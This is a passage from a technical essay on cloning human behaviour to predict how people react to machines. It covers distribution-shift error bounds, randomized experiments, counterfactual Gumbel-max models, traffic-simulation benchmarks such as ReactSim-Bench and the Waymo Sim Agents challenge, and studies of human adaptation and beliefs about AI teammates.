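Suppose now that the recordings include every cause and the clone uses the right ones. It can still fail if the machine often does something that recorded partners rarely did. Let $x$ stand for a situation together with the machine's action in it. Write $p(x)$ for how often $x$ occurs in the recordings, $q(x)$ for how often it will occur under the new machine policy, and $e(x)$ for the clone's average error there, which can't be negative. The expected error in use is

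$$\sum_x q(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,e(x) \le C\sum_x p(x)\,e(x), \qquad C = \max_x \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which introduces the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. The second replaces each ratio with the largest one, so the error in use is at most the largest density ratio times the error on the recordings.

In an invented example, one machine action makes up 0.1% of the recordings and 50% of deployment, so its density ratio is 500. If the clone has an error of 1 on this action and 0 on all others, its average error is 0.001 on the recordings and 0.5 in deployment. The bound gives the same deployment error, 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 in deployment would require an error below 0.0001 on the recordings. If the action never occurs in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

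Weighting each recorded error by its density ratio gives an estimate of the error in use, but that estimate may rest on very few cases. In a test set of 18,000 steps, about the number used to train one kitchen clone, the rare action would occur only 18 times. Even if the clone predicted all 18 responses correctly, its true failure rate on such responses could still be about 15%, or higher if the steps came from only one or two games. The calculation also needs $q$, which nobody knows exactly before deployment because it depends on how people respond to the machine.

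For a clone that takes the whole history as input, the ratio can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If recorded partners took a certain action half the time at each step and the machine always takes it, the ratio is 2 after one step and 1,024 after ten. A clone that depends only on the current state may avoid this growth, because different histories can lead to the same state.

The bound assumes that people respond to $x$ the same way in the recordings and in use, so it does not account for errors due to hidden causes. If the machine in the merging example merged at random in 42% of encounters, as often as the recorded drivers did, the density ratio would be 1 for both merging and not merging, but the clone's prediction would still be 30 percentage points too high.

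The bound describes the worst case, and a model may do reasonably well outside its training data. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. It succeeded 98.6% of the time there, 71.1% when they moved the reward to the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The agent learned by trial and error rather than by copying a person, but the result shows that performance can fall gradually and unevenly. Predicting such results in advance requires an assumption about similarity, for example that people respond to a slightly faster merge much as they do to the merges on record. This assumption is reasonable for small changes but much weaker for an action people have never seen, so someone has to measure their reactions to it.

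A planner makes the problem worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. If the clone wrongly predicts that everyone will yield to some strange maneuver, the planner is likely to choose that maneuver. Tang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to train a model from recordings to be accurate for every possible plan. They recommend adding a detector for unfamiliar plans to keep the planner from exploiting the model's errors.

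### When randomized machine actions are enough

If a machine decides by coin toss whether to merge, its merges are independent of the cue. About 40% of the merges will follow a cue, and the share of drivers who yield will be close to the true 0.56. With 400 random merges, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The experimenter doesn't need to know that the cue exists, which is the main advantage of randomizing over trying to record every possible cause.

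Randomization also helps with coverage, but only for actions the machine tries. A kitchen machine that chose evenly among its six actions would keep the density ratio for any single choice at or below 6. For plans that last several steps, the machine has to randomize at each step, and any particular long sequence will still be rare. Ten choices between two actions allow 1,024 sequences, and predicting responses to all of them requires some assumption about which sequences people treat alike.

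The result is an average over the people and situations in the experiment. If 70% of drivers on another road give a cue, about 76% of drivers there will yield to the same machine. The 0.56 also won't apply to a later version of the machine that can detect cues, unless the experiment recorded them. It also reflects how people behaved during the experiment, and their behavior may change as they get used to the machine.

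In the two-cook kitchen, such an experiment is easy and harmless. The machine could stand in front of the pot at random moments. Tang and colleagues describe real-world comparisons of this kind in traffic as expensive and dangerous. Randomization there might be limited to safe choices, such as merging half a second earlier or later, which would leave the response to a forced merge unknown. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) also mention interactive simulation and natural experiments, in which an outside event varies the action. They point out that observational data record outcomes only for the actions somebody took, so claims about other actions need explicit causal assumptions.

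### The same person, the same day

Suppose randomized trials have shown that cooks put their onion on the counter 60% of the time when their partner blocks the pot and 30% of the time when the pot is clear. We take these invented figures to be exact and the same for every cook. In one game, the partner blocked the pot and the cook put her onion on the counter. Would she have done so if the pot had been clear?

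Let the number $u$ stand for everything else that affected her choice at that moment, such as her mood or where she was looking. It is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here are two models of how $u$ affects her choice.

| | Pot blocked | Pot clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Counter if $u$ is below 0.6 | Counter if $u$ is below 0.3 |
| Model B | Counter if $u$ is below 0.6 | Counter if $u$ is above 0.7 |

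Both models give a 60% probability that she puts the onion down when the pot is blocked and 30% when it is clear. Since she put the onion down with the pot blocked, her $u$ was below 0.6. In model A, there is a 50% probability that it was also below 0.3, in which case she would have put the onion down even if the pot had been clear. In model B, she certainly wouldn't have. No experiment can decide between the models, because no one can observe the same moment both with the pot blocked and with it clear.

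Average outcomes can't distinguish the two models either. For cooks who kept hold of their onion with the pot blocked, model A gives a probability of 0 that they would have put it down with the pot clear, and model B gives 0.75. When the cooks who did put it down are included, both models give the correct overall rate of 30%. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proves a general version of this for expected rewards. Counterfactual results, averaged over the observed episodes, equal the interventional result, so a model can get the averages right and still be wrong about individuals.

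With only two possible actions, the monotonicity assumption is enough to determine the answer. Here it means that blocking the pot never stops a cook from putting down an onion she would otherwise have put down. This rules out model B and gives 0.5. The assumption is plausible, but it would be false for a cook who normally leaves spare onions on the counter and holds on to one whenever she has to wait.

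The usual definition of monotonicity doesn't apply when there are more than two actions. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, whose probabilities change as follows.

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred, and we want to know what would have happened after the change. We can lay the outcomes side by side along a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and select the outcome that contains the point $u$. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 would have become outcome 3, but if they are in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have become outcome 4. The first answer is odd, because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

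Oberst and Sontag avoid such answers by assuming a particular mechanism, the Gumbel-max model. Applied to a cook, it gives each action $a$ its own random number $g_a$, and she takes the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\log \pi_H(a \mid s) + g_a\big], \qquad g_a = -\log(-\log u_a),$$

where each $u_a$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. This reproduces any set of action probabilities exactly, so one can add it to an existing clone without retraining. To answer a counterfactual question, a program samples many sets of $g_a$ for which the observed action wins. It keeps these numbers, replaces the probabilities with those for the other situation, and counts which action now wins.

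An action can replace the observed one only if its probability rises by a larger factor than the observed action's. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 keeps its probability and outcome 3 loses some, so outcome 3 can't replace outcome 2, but outcome 4 can. This requirement seems reasonable, but the data would look the same if people's choices worked in some other way, and Oberst and Sontag stress that data can't test such assumptions.

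The Gumbel-max model also uses fresh random numbers at each step, so a cook's unusual slowness throughout a game won't affect predictions of her next action unless the clone's probabilities already depend on her identity or history. Déletang and colleagues' two-room example instead handled lasting traits by listing the possible types of agent. They found a probability of 0.992 that the agent would also have taken the red pill with the other gate open, but this figure depends on there being only two types. Adding a third, equally common type that takes red in the first room and green in the second lowers the probability to about 0.5 on the same evidence, which is why they insist on a suitable reference population.

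Someone with full access to a program can get around this by restoring the same internal state and random numbers, opening the other gate, and watching what the program does. Researchers can at best observe a cook in many similar situations, blocking the pot at random in some of them. That would show whether she habitually uses the counter, and so narrow down her type. They would still have to make assumptions about whatever was peculiar to that one moment.

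## Reactions to machine actions missing from the recordings

The most direct tests of how clones react to new machine actions come from simulated traffic. Developers of self-driving cars want to test a new driving program on recorded road scenes before trying it on real roads. The program will rarely drive exactly as the recorded car did, so the simulator has to predict how the surrounding drivers would have responded.

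### Three ways to simulate other drivers

The simplest method is log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats its recorded path whatever the self-driving car does. If the self-driving car brakes where the recorded car kept going, the vehicle behind drives into it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) that log replay makes real drivers look much more aggressive than they are.

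A second method controls the other vehicles with a rule. The simulator for nuPlan, a collection of over 1,000 hours of recorded driving, offers both log replay and a reactive mode, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). In the reactive mode, vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the center of their lane and adjust their speed using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, because the designers considered them too uncooperative to model. The formula accounts only for the vehicle directly ahead. According to *nuPlan-R* (2025), this makes the simulated drivers react late in complicated scenes, although they are generally overcautious. Montali and colleagues likewise call such vehicles "overly accommodating".

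The third method clones the drivers' behavior. SMART, one of the leading models, cuts recorded paths into short movements and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list. It then predicts every vehicle's next movement from the map and the movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. Other models use diffusion, which starts from random paths and refines them in many small steps into plausible ones.

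### A realism test without surprises

Waymo, a self-driving car company, has run a public competition for such models since 2023. Each model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It must produce 32 versions of each future, according to the competition's web page, *Sim Agents*. The scoring program then uses these versions to calculate the probability of what really happened, based on nine quantities such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. The realism score is a weighted average of the results. In 2025 Waymo added a measure for traffic light violations.

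The self-driving car is one of the vehicles the model simulates. Montali and colleagues require every entry to have the form

$$q(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{AV}} \mid o_{<t})\; q(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t}),$$

where $o_t$ stands for the positions of everyone at time $t$ and $o_{<t}$ for the map, the traffic signals and everything that has happened so far. The first factor moves the self-driving car (AV, for autonomous vehicle) and the second moves everyone else. In principle, a developer could remove the first factor and insert a different driving program. In the competition, however, the same entrant supplies both factors, and the scoring uses them together. The simulated drivers therefore only ever meet a car that behaves as the model expects.

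A model can do well on this test and still drive badly. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a small version of SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, with programs that learned mainly by practising with copies of themselves. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 compared with at most 0.725 for the others, but it collided more and completed fewer trips.

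### ReactSim-Bench

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took control of the self-driving car away from the model. Their test has 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the car leaves its recorded path and follows one that the researchers chose in advance. Each scene has one second of history and eight seconds of simulation, as in the Waymo competition. The model sees where the car has gone so far, but not where it will go next.

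They started with scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to matter. They then ran an existing driving program, Diffusion Planner, 16 times on each scene, withholding the route and adding extra randomness to produce varied paths. A filter discarded paths that stayed too close to the recorded one, left the road, were physically impossible, hardly affected anyone, or ran into a stationary or slow vehicle. People then checked the remaining paths for conflicts that the other drivers could avoid by behaving reasonably, keeping at most one path per scene.

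The car departs from its recorded motion in three ways. In 937 scenes it roughly follows its recorded route but speeds up, slows down or stops. In 900 it heads the same way but takes a different position across the road, for example by changing lanes or merging elsewhere. In the other 799 it goes in another direction, such as turning where the recorded car went straight. With log replay, these departures caused at least one collision with the car in 83% of scenes, and in 98% some vehicle came within half a second of hitting it.

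The main measure is the average number of vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the self-driving car. A vehicle is at fault if, for example, its front bumper strikes the self-driving car. It is not at fault if it has stopped or if the self-driving car hits it from behind. Other measures cover near misses, collisions among the simulated vehicles, time off the road, driving against traffic, and acceleration or steering beyond fixed physical limits.

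Zhang and colleagues trained six models on about 640,000 other nuPlan scenes. They also scored the models in a realism test, where each model controlled the self-driving car as well.

| Model | At-fault collisions per scene, realism test | At-fault collisions per scene, reactive test | Average distance from recorded path, realism test | Steps beyond acceleration limit, reactive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
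| Log replay | – | 0.983 | – | 0.2% |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 | 1.94 m | 10.9% |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 | 1.16 m | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 | 2.55 m | 0.6% |
| CATK | 0.0095 | 0.143 | 0.80 m | 10.3% |
| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.142 | 0.80 m | 9.7% |
| TrajTok | 0.0099 | 0.141 | 0.83 m | 3.2% |

CTG and VBD use diffusion. MTR was designed to forecast paths rather than run a simulation. CATK is SMART with further training on its own rollouts, and TrajTok uses a different list of movements.

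All six models react to some extent. SMART has 86% fewer at-fault collisions than log replay in the same scenes. But its at-fault collision rate is 11 times as high as in the realism test, and the rates of CATK and TrajTok rise even more.

In one scene, the self-driving car merges from a ramp onto the main road earlier than it did in the recording, so the driver behind has to make room. TrajTok slows that driver in time. CATK slows the driver too little, and CTG hardly changes the driver's speed, so both simulations end in a collision. CTG's driver stays close to the recorded path, although that recording was not in the model's training data. The model apparently predicted what drivers usually do on this road and gave too little weight to the car in front.

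Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models don't necessarily react better, and give two examples. MTR's simulated paths were farther from the recorded ones than CTG's, but MTR had less than a quarter as many collisions in the reactive test. CATK was slightly more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse. The second example is very weak because the models differed by about two collisions in 2,636 scenes. The four best models are too close to rank on this measure.

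The first example holds up, but it concerns only one part of the realism test. Collision counts in that test rank the six models in the same order as the reactive test, except for the three best, which are practically tied. Someone using those counts to choose a model would have chosen well but badly underestimated how often it fails when the car does something unexpected.

### Where the extra collisions come from

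Poor predictions of human reactions probably don't explain the whole elevenfold increase. The researchers selected scenes in which the car causes trouble, whereas in the realism test it drives roughly as the recorded car did, so even a perfect model of human drivers would probably have more collisions in the selected scenes. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the realism figures come from the same 2,636 scenes, but the car's path would be easier in the realism test either way.

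The self-driving car also follows its chosen path without reacting to anyone else, so the simulated drivers have to do all the avoiding. On a real road, a driver who merges too early and sees another vehicle approaching may brake or pull back. Log replay has the same flaw with the roles reversed, because the recorded drivers don't react to the self-driving car.

Another part of the increase occurs because the model no longer controls the car, even if the car does nothing unusual. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Simulation* with TrafficBots V1.5, another learned traffic model. They ran 4,393 scenes twice, once with the model controlling every road user and once with the self-driving car replaying its recorded path. An accurate model should have had no difficulty with the second run, because the car did what it had done on the real road.

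In one scene the traffic light turns yellow. When the model controls the car, the car drives through the intersection and the vehicle behind follows. When the car instead stops in the simulation, as it did in the recording, the vehicle behind runs into it. A driving program trained in this simulator would learn that stopping at a yellow light is dangerous.

For the vehicles scored in the Waymo competition, the replayed path lowered the realism score by more than 0.05 in 16.7% of scenes. The share rose to 24.8% when Schofield and colleagues also scored the vehicles that had influenced the recorded car's driving, some of which the competition leaves out. A drop of 0.05 is as large as the gap between TrafficBots and the competition's leading model at the time. A scene counted if the score fell by that much either with the self-driving car included or with it left out.

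These shares probably overstate the harm. With the self-driving car left out of the score, realism fell by more than 0.05 in 14.2% of scenes in the larger test, but it also rose by more than 0.05 in 10.9%. Schofield and colleagues interpret the rises as cases where the model's handling of the car had disrupted the traffic. But the simulations are random, so repeating them unchanged would also raise some scores and lower others. Comparing two runs with the same setup would show how much of the effect is chance. The yellow-light collision is harder to dismiss, since the recorded driver behind evidently stopped in time.

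One could separate the causes in ReactSim-Bench by running the same scenes with the model controlling the car, with the car replaying its recorded path, and with the car on its new path. The change in results from the first run to the second would measure the effect of taking control of the car away from the model. The change from the second to the third would reflect both the difficulty of the new situation and the model's errors about how people handle it. Only data from real drivers in similar situations could separate those two.

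The departures are also fairly ordinary driving. Turning, braking and changing lanes are all common in nuPlan, and the filter removed anything a car couldn't reasonably do. These actions are missing from the recording of that scene, but similar ones occur many times in the training data. Conflicts this close are probably rare in that data, because human drivers usually act earlier to avoid them. So ReactSim-Bench mostly tests familiar actions in dangerously tight situations. A machine with its own driving style would take the models further from their data.

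### How often the model looks again

A traffic model can predict several steps at once and carry them out before it processes the self-driving car's latest actions. In the main ReactSim-Bench results, the models make a new prediction every half second, during which a car moving at 15 meters per second travels 7.5 meters. If the self-driving car brakes just after a prediction, the vehicle behind it keeps following that prediction until the next one.

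Zhang and colleagues tested several intervals between predictions. Predicting more than once a second generally reduced collisions, because the model received information about the car's actions sooner. However, errors can also compound more when predictions are frequent. The best interval varied by model.

In the Waymo competition, models benefit from predicting less often. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored higher on realism when they predicted less than once every two seconds. Such a model doesn't need frequent updates because it controls all the vehicles, so only its own random choices can produce unexpected events. Because of this advantage, Waymo requires at least one prediction per second. An engineer who tuned a model for realism alone would choose the longest interval allowed, which would tend to make its reactions worse.

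Neither test shows which interval best matches human drivers. They also take time to notice that another car is braking, and a simulated driver that responds faster than any person could will avoid collisions that people would have had.

### Avoiding a collision and predicting a driver

ReactSim-Bench scores whether the simulated drivers avoid the self-driving car and obey the rules of the road and of physics. No recording shows what the real drivers would have done if the car had taken a different path, so the researchers could not compare the simulated reactions with real ones. A change that makes a model less accurate at predicting real drivers can therefore raise its score.

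Suppose a self-driving car forces its way into a lane. Of 100 real drivers in the position behind it, 70 would brake, 20 would move to the next lane, and 10 would keep going and expect the car to back out. One clone predicts these probabilities exactly. Another gives braking 98% and the other two responses 1% each. The test car never backs out, so the first clone collides in about 10 of 100 runs and the second in about 1. The second clone therefore does better on collisions, even though it predicts the drivers' real responses less accurately, with an average log loss of 1.40 compared with 0.80 for the first.

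A model in which every driver braked gently to a halt at the start of each scene would be an even worse predictor, but it would also do well. It would have very few at-fault collisions, stay on the road and never drive the wrong way. ReactSim-Bench doesn't count a collision against a stopped vehicle or measure whether vehicles get anywhere. Montali and colleagues rejected collision rate as a measure of realism because vehicles that never move can bring it to zero. The braking model would fail the realism test badly, so the two tests together are more informative than either alone.

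High collision rates are more informative than low ones. The people who checked the scenes kept conflicts that a reasonable driver could avoid, so real drivers would presumably avoid most of them. If so, a clone with an at-fault collision in roughly one scene out of seven mispredicts many drivers, and CTG, with a rate of 0.62, must mispredict far more. But a rate of 0.01 in a future model would not by itself show that the model predicts people well, since nobody knows what the human rate would be.

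SMART's vehicles exceed the acceleration limit of 6 meters per second squared on 9.7% of steps, compared with 0.2% for the recorded drivers. Real drivers would brake harder than usual in these scenes, but they probably wouldn't exceed the limit that often. SMART's list of movements may be part of the cause, since TrajTok uses a different list and exceeds the limit on only 3.2% of steps while avoiding about as many collisions. MTR does as well as SMART on collisions but exceeds the steering limit on 14.3% of steps. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know how hard a human driver would have had to brake, though perhaps not much to one who only needs traffic that gets out of the way.

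### Forced cut-ins and outside planners

Other tests from 2026 have the same limitation, sometimes in a stronger form. In *CausalDrive*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that generates driver's-view video of the road from the first frame, the self-driving car's path and a short text about how people in the scene behave. The researchers gave the model aggressive paths, such as forced cut-ins, and counted how often the neighboring drivers "correctly" slowed down.

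| Simulator | Neighbors yield | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0% | 100% |
| Vista, an earlier video model | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| CausalDrive, with the text "Polite" | 82.0% | 18.0% |

Yielding is the correct response here by definition, and the text given to the model specifies it. With different text and the same car path, CausalDrive can show the neighboring cars rushing ahead instead, which is useful for testing a driving program against several kinds of driver. But the 82% depends on a setting the user chose, so using it as a prediction would require knowing how many real drivers are polite.

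The training data may also make yielding look more common than it is. Yan and colleagues searched driving records for cut-ins and kept only those where the driver behind braked noticeably or the time to a collision suddenly dropped, which they labeled as forced braking. They left out cut-ins that the driver behind hardly responded to. A fifth of the clips come from CARLA, a driving simulator in which the other vehicles follow programmed rules, so the model learned the reactions in those clips from software instead of people.

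In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) let two outside driving programs, one rule-based and one learned from data, control the self-driving car. Their traffic model, AutoWorld, also uses the car's laser scans, which can show obstacles that block a driver's view. The table compares AutoWorld with Nexus, an earlier diffusion model.

| | Collisions with the self-driving car | Time off the road | Physically feasible motion |
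|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld, model controls the car | – | 5.9% | 94.9% |
| AutoWorld, rule-based program | 10.5% | 12.7% | 89.4% |
| AutoWorld, learned program | 13.1% | 13.3% | 88.1% |
| Nexus, model controls the car | – | 16.0% | 84.4% |
| Nexus, rule-based program | 34.5% | 17.9% | 81.6% |
| Nexus, learned program | 38.3% | 21.8% | 74.5% |

AutoWorld's time off the road more than doubled when another program drove the car, although Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe it as robust to outside control and it is clearly better than Nexus here. Both traffic models had more collisions with the learned driving program, so the collision figures probably depend partly on how well the program drives. Unlike the paths in ReactSim-Bench, these driving programs respond to the traffic, which makes the test more like real use but also makes it harder to tell what caused a collision.

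### Asking people whether a reaction looks right

*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another video model and deals with the missing data by asking people to judge how plausible the simulated responses are. The researchers changed the car's path in recorded scenes so that it switched lanes, sped up, slowed down or stopped. Viewers then compared ReactDrive's video with one from an earlier model, without knowing which was which, and preferred the drivers' reactions in ReactDrive's video in 598 of 623 comparisons (96.0%).

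This is strong evidence that ReactDrive's reactions look better than those of the five earlier models taken together, but it does not show how accurate they are. The viewers also preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 91.8% of comparisons, and some of the other videos contained distorted vehicles or a truck that appeared from nowhere. A driver's reaction is hard to judge in such a video, and a viewer might easily rate it lower because of the poor picture.

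When the car kept to its recorded path, Wang and colleagues could compare the simulated drivers with the real ones. ReactDrive's average error was 9.6% smaller than that of the best earlier model on Waymo's recordings and 25.5% smaller on nuPlan's. These gains are much smaller than one might expect from a 96% preference, and they were measured only on the car's recorded path.

Viewers' judgments also depend on what people expect drivers to do. In *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024), people in a traffic simulator judged whether a vehicle that cut in had a human driver. They answered yes 75% of the time for a real human, 62.5% for each of two computer models and 12.5% for a rule-based model. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight participants, in which case the human and the two better models differ by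 only one person's answer. A quarter of the answers about the human driver were wrong, so looking human is different from predicting what a human would do.

### Measuring what drivers do

None of these studies compares a clone's predicted reactions with those of real drivers facing the same unrecorded maneuver, and published comparisons of this kind are hard to find for driving clones. *nuPlan-R* comes a little closer by comparing how near vehicles come to colliding in simulated and real traffic. Its learned drivers match the real pattern better than the rule-based ones do. But that pattern describes ordinary traffic as a whole, so a model could match it and still be wrong about how people would react to a particular maneuver.

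*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's recordings from cities including San Francisco and Phoenix to compare how people cut in ahead of self-driving cars and human drivers. Drivers who cut in ahead of a self-driving car left a median gap of 7.6 meters, about 2 meters less than ahead of a human driver, and did so at speeds 37% higher. If the difference is due to how people treat the machine, a clone trained only on encounters between human drivers would predict gaps that are too large ahead of self-driving cars.

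The recordings can't show that people cut in closer to self-driving cars because the cars are self-driving. Self-driving cars keep a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which may give people room to cut in closer to them. The comparison vehicles were up to 75 meters away from the self-driving car, where traffic may have been denser or lighter. Researchers could still test a clone on such data by training it without any encounters with self-driving cars and then checking whether it predicts the smaller gaps.

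Driving simulators can supply the missing reactions more directly, because a researcher can make a car cut in on a person without endangering anyone. Researchers have already used them to test models of a different kind. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which models the mental processes behind drivers' evasive actions instead of cloning recorded behavior, cites a 2020 simulator study that examined how drivers respond when automation fails without warning and compared several computational models of braking. A similar experiment could present the ReactSim-Bench scenes to real drivers and compute each clone's log loss on their actions. Drivers may take more risks in a simulator than on the road, but the experiment would still show whether the models with the fewest collisions are also the best predictors.

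Chess offers an easier version of the same test. Many people play against engines, which often choose moves that people rarely make. A researcher could train a clone only on games between people, then test how well it predicts human replies to an engine. Comparing its accuracy after common and uncommon engine moves, in positions of similar difficulty, would show how much accuracy falls as the machine's actions become less familiar.

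## People who learn about the machine and adapt to it

A driver who meets the same self-driving car every morning may yield the first few times, then stop once she notices that the car always brakes. Most clones use a fixed rule to map the present situation to an action, so they predict the same response every morning. People may also change their goals while working with a machine, and some treat a partner differently as soon as they hear that it is an AI.

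### A consistent cook who looks random

Suppose a cook waits the first three times her partner blocks the pot in a game and goes around every time after that. She follows this rule without exception. Her policy has the form $\pi_H(a \mid h)$, where the history $h$ lists every state and action so far, including the present state $s$. A clone that receives only $s$ can at best learn an average:

$$\hat\pi_H(a \mid s) = \sum_h P_D(h \mid s)\,\pi_H(a \mid h).$$

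$P_D(h \mid s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ that came after history $h$. If her recorded partners blocked the pot six times per game, the data contain three waits and three detours per game in apparently identical situations. The clone gives each a probability of 0.5, so its log loss at these moments can't fall below 0.69. A researcher could easily attribute this loss to human randomness.

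The average also depends on the partners in the recordings. The same cook walks around the machine 90% of the time if it blocks the pot 30 times per game, but always waits if it blocks the pot only twice. The clone predicts that she walks around it 50% of the time in both cases.

Adding the number of earlier blocks to the input would fix this example completely. In general, people don't remember a whole history, so a model can replace it with a few hidden quantities. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, use two:

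$$a^H_t = \pi_H(s_t, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, \phi_t).$$

The variable $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving. The function $g_s$ describes how the machine's actions change that strategy, $\phi$ describes how this person adapts, and $g_l$ describes how $\phi$ itself can change. With a constant $\phi$, a driver might become more defensive each time the machine's car merges in front of her, but if $\phi$ changes, she may respond to the tenth merge by speeding up to keep the car out.

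*NestRL* (2026) takes a similar approach in Overcooked, describing each type of human partner by a convention, such as a preferred recipe, and a rule for adapting to the robot.

Giving the model a person's history helps only if the history goes back far enough. The seven earlier positions that improved Maia-3's predictions would not cover something a cook learned 200 timesteps ago, and no input covers what she learned before the recording began. A new machine also creates histories that the recordings don't contain. If recorded partners never blocked the pot more than six times, the data don't show whether a cook gives up on the soup after the twentieth block.

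A subtler problem is that a person's history can reveal what she is like, and a clone may mistake this for an effect of that history. Suppose half of all cooks are patient and wait 90% of the time at first and 70% after many blocks, while the rest wait 30% of the time at first and 10% after many blocks. Human partners soon learn which cooks are patient and block them more, so nine in ten of the cooks they block many times are patient. In the recordings, cooks therefore wait 60% of the time at first and 64% after many blocks, although every cook has become less willing to wait. If a machine blocks everyone equally often, cooks will wait only 40% of the time after many blocks. Including each cook's earlier responses in the input would help the clone tell patient cooks from impatient ones, but a few responses are only a rough guide to how patient a cook is.

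### The 2024 study of beliefs about AI intention

Unlike the traffic tests, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) had recordings of real people responding to new machine behavior, though for a much simpler task. A person and an AI move at the same time on an eight-by-eight grid with four goals. The person can reach one star and one triangle, and the AI can reach the other star and triangle. They score if both reach the same kind of goal within 20 actions without colliding. They can see each other but can't communicate.

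In the first experiment, 190 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each played 30 games with an AI teammate. Of the three kinds of teammate, one picked a goal at random and took the shortest path, one had learned by playing with itself, and one followed a jointly optimized plan. The researchers told participants which goal to head for, and the AI headed for the matching one.

A clone that received the current layout predicted 79.0% of the actions taken by people held out of training, compared with 44.6% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. Some of that gap may arise because a grid often has several equally short paths, while the shortest-path model has to predict a single step.

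Yu and colleagues also tested clones across the three teammate conditions. Accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 78.9%, and because they found no significant differences, they pooled the data into a single human model. These tests are evidence of transfer because they compare predictions with what people did beside a different machine. They suggest that how people walk to a known goal depends little on which of these teammates is beside them.

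It is much weaker evidence that people don't adapt. All three teammates were heading for the matching goal, so they differed mainly in their routes. None of them deliberately blocked the person, switched goals halfway or stood still. Participants also knew where to go, so they had little reason to work out the teammate's goal. They still had to avoid collisions, but most steps in such a game bring the player closer to the goal.

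Average one-step accuracy can also barely change when people act completely differently at the few moments when the teammate matters. If people with another teammate did something entirely different at one decision in 29, a clone's accuracy could fall by 3.5 percentage points, the whole range that Yu and colleagues observed. The spread could equally be due to chance or to differences between the groups of people. Scoring only the steps where the two players were close together would be more informative, and so would scoring the first ten games separately from the last ten.

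### When people had to guess the goal

People's responses to the teammate became easier to see when Yu and colleagues stopped telling participants where to go. In this experiment, 400 people each played with one of five AI teammates. The clone needs a goal as input, and it was 61.15% accurate when given a randomly chosen goal.

Yu and colleagues then added a model of what the person believes about the AI. It assumes that she expects the AI to move roughly as people do, and that she updates her belief about its goal $g$ after each step:

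$$B(g) \propto \lambda(g)\prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g).$$

Here $\lambda$ is her belief at the start and $\pi$ is the clone from the first experiment, applied to the AI's moves. The full formula also includes the rules of the grid, which are the same for both goals and cancel out. Suppose she starts undecided, and the AI takes a step that the clone gives probability 0.6 if the goal is the star and 0.3 if it is the triangle. Her belief in the star rises to 2/3, and a second step of the same kind raises it to 4/5. She might now walk to the star, although from the same square she would have gone to the triangle if the AI had come from the other direction.

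With belief inference, accuracy rose to 73.19%. This fits what Yu and colleagues found when they gave their model more of the action history. But a random goal is a poor comparison, because a person's own earlier steps also show where she is going. A clone that inferred her goal from those steps alone would be a stricter test of whether beliefs about the AI add anything.

One layout shows the teammate's influence more directly. An AI trained with the belief model moved upward at the start, toward the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star too. An AI trained only with itself moved downward, which gave no clear sign of its goal, and 5 of its 13 partners reached the matching goal. The groups are small, and Yu and colleagues chose this layout because the teammates' results differed there. Still, a clone that ignored the AI's movements would predict the same choice in both groups.

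The belief model did less well when Yu and colleagues tested it on beliefs themselves. In a smaller grid, 200 people watched another player's recorded steps and guessed which of two goals the player was heading for. They were right 59% of the time. The belief model matched their guesses 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a version built on the assumption that players take shortest paths. The belief model's log loss was 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms) that a model would score by always giving both goals even odds. So the belief model may help predict where people walk even if it doesn't accurately describe what they believe.

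Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes behavior and beliefs don't change over time. The belief model starts over in every game, so a person who has learned from 20 games that this AI tends to wait for her gets the same prediction as a newcomer.

### Drivers who stop yielding

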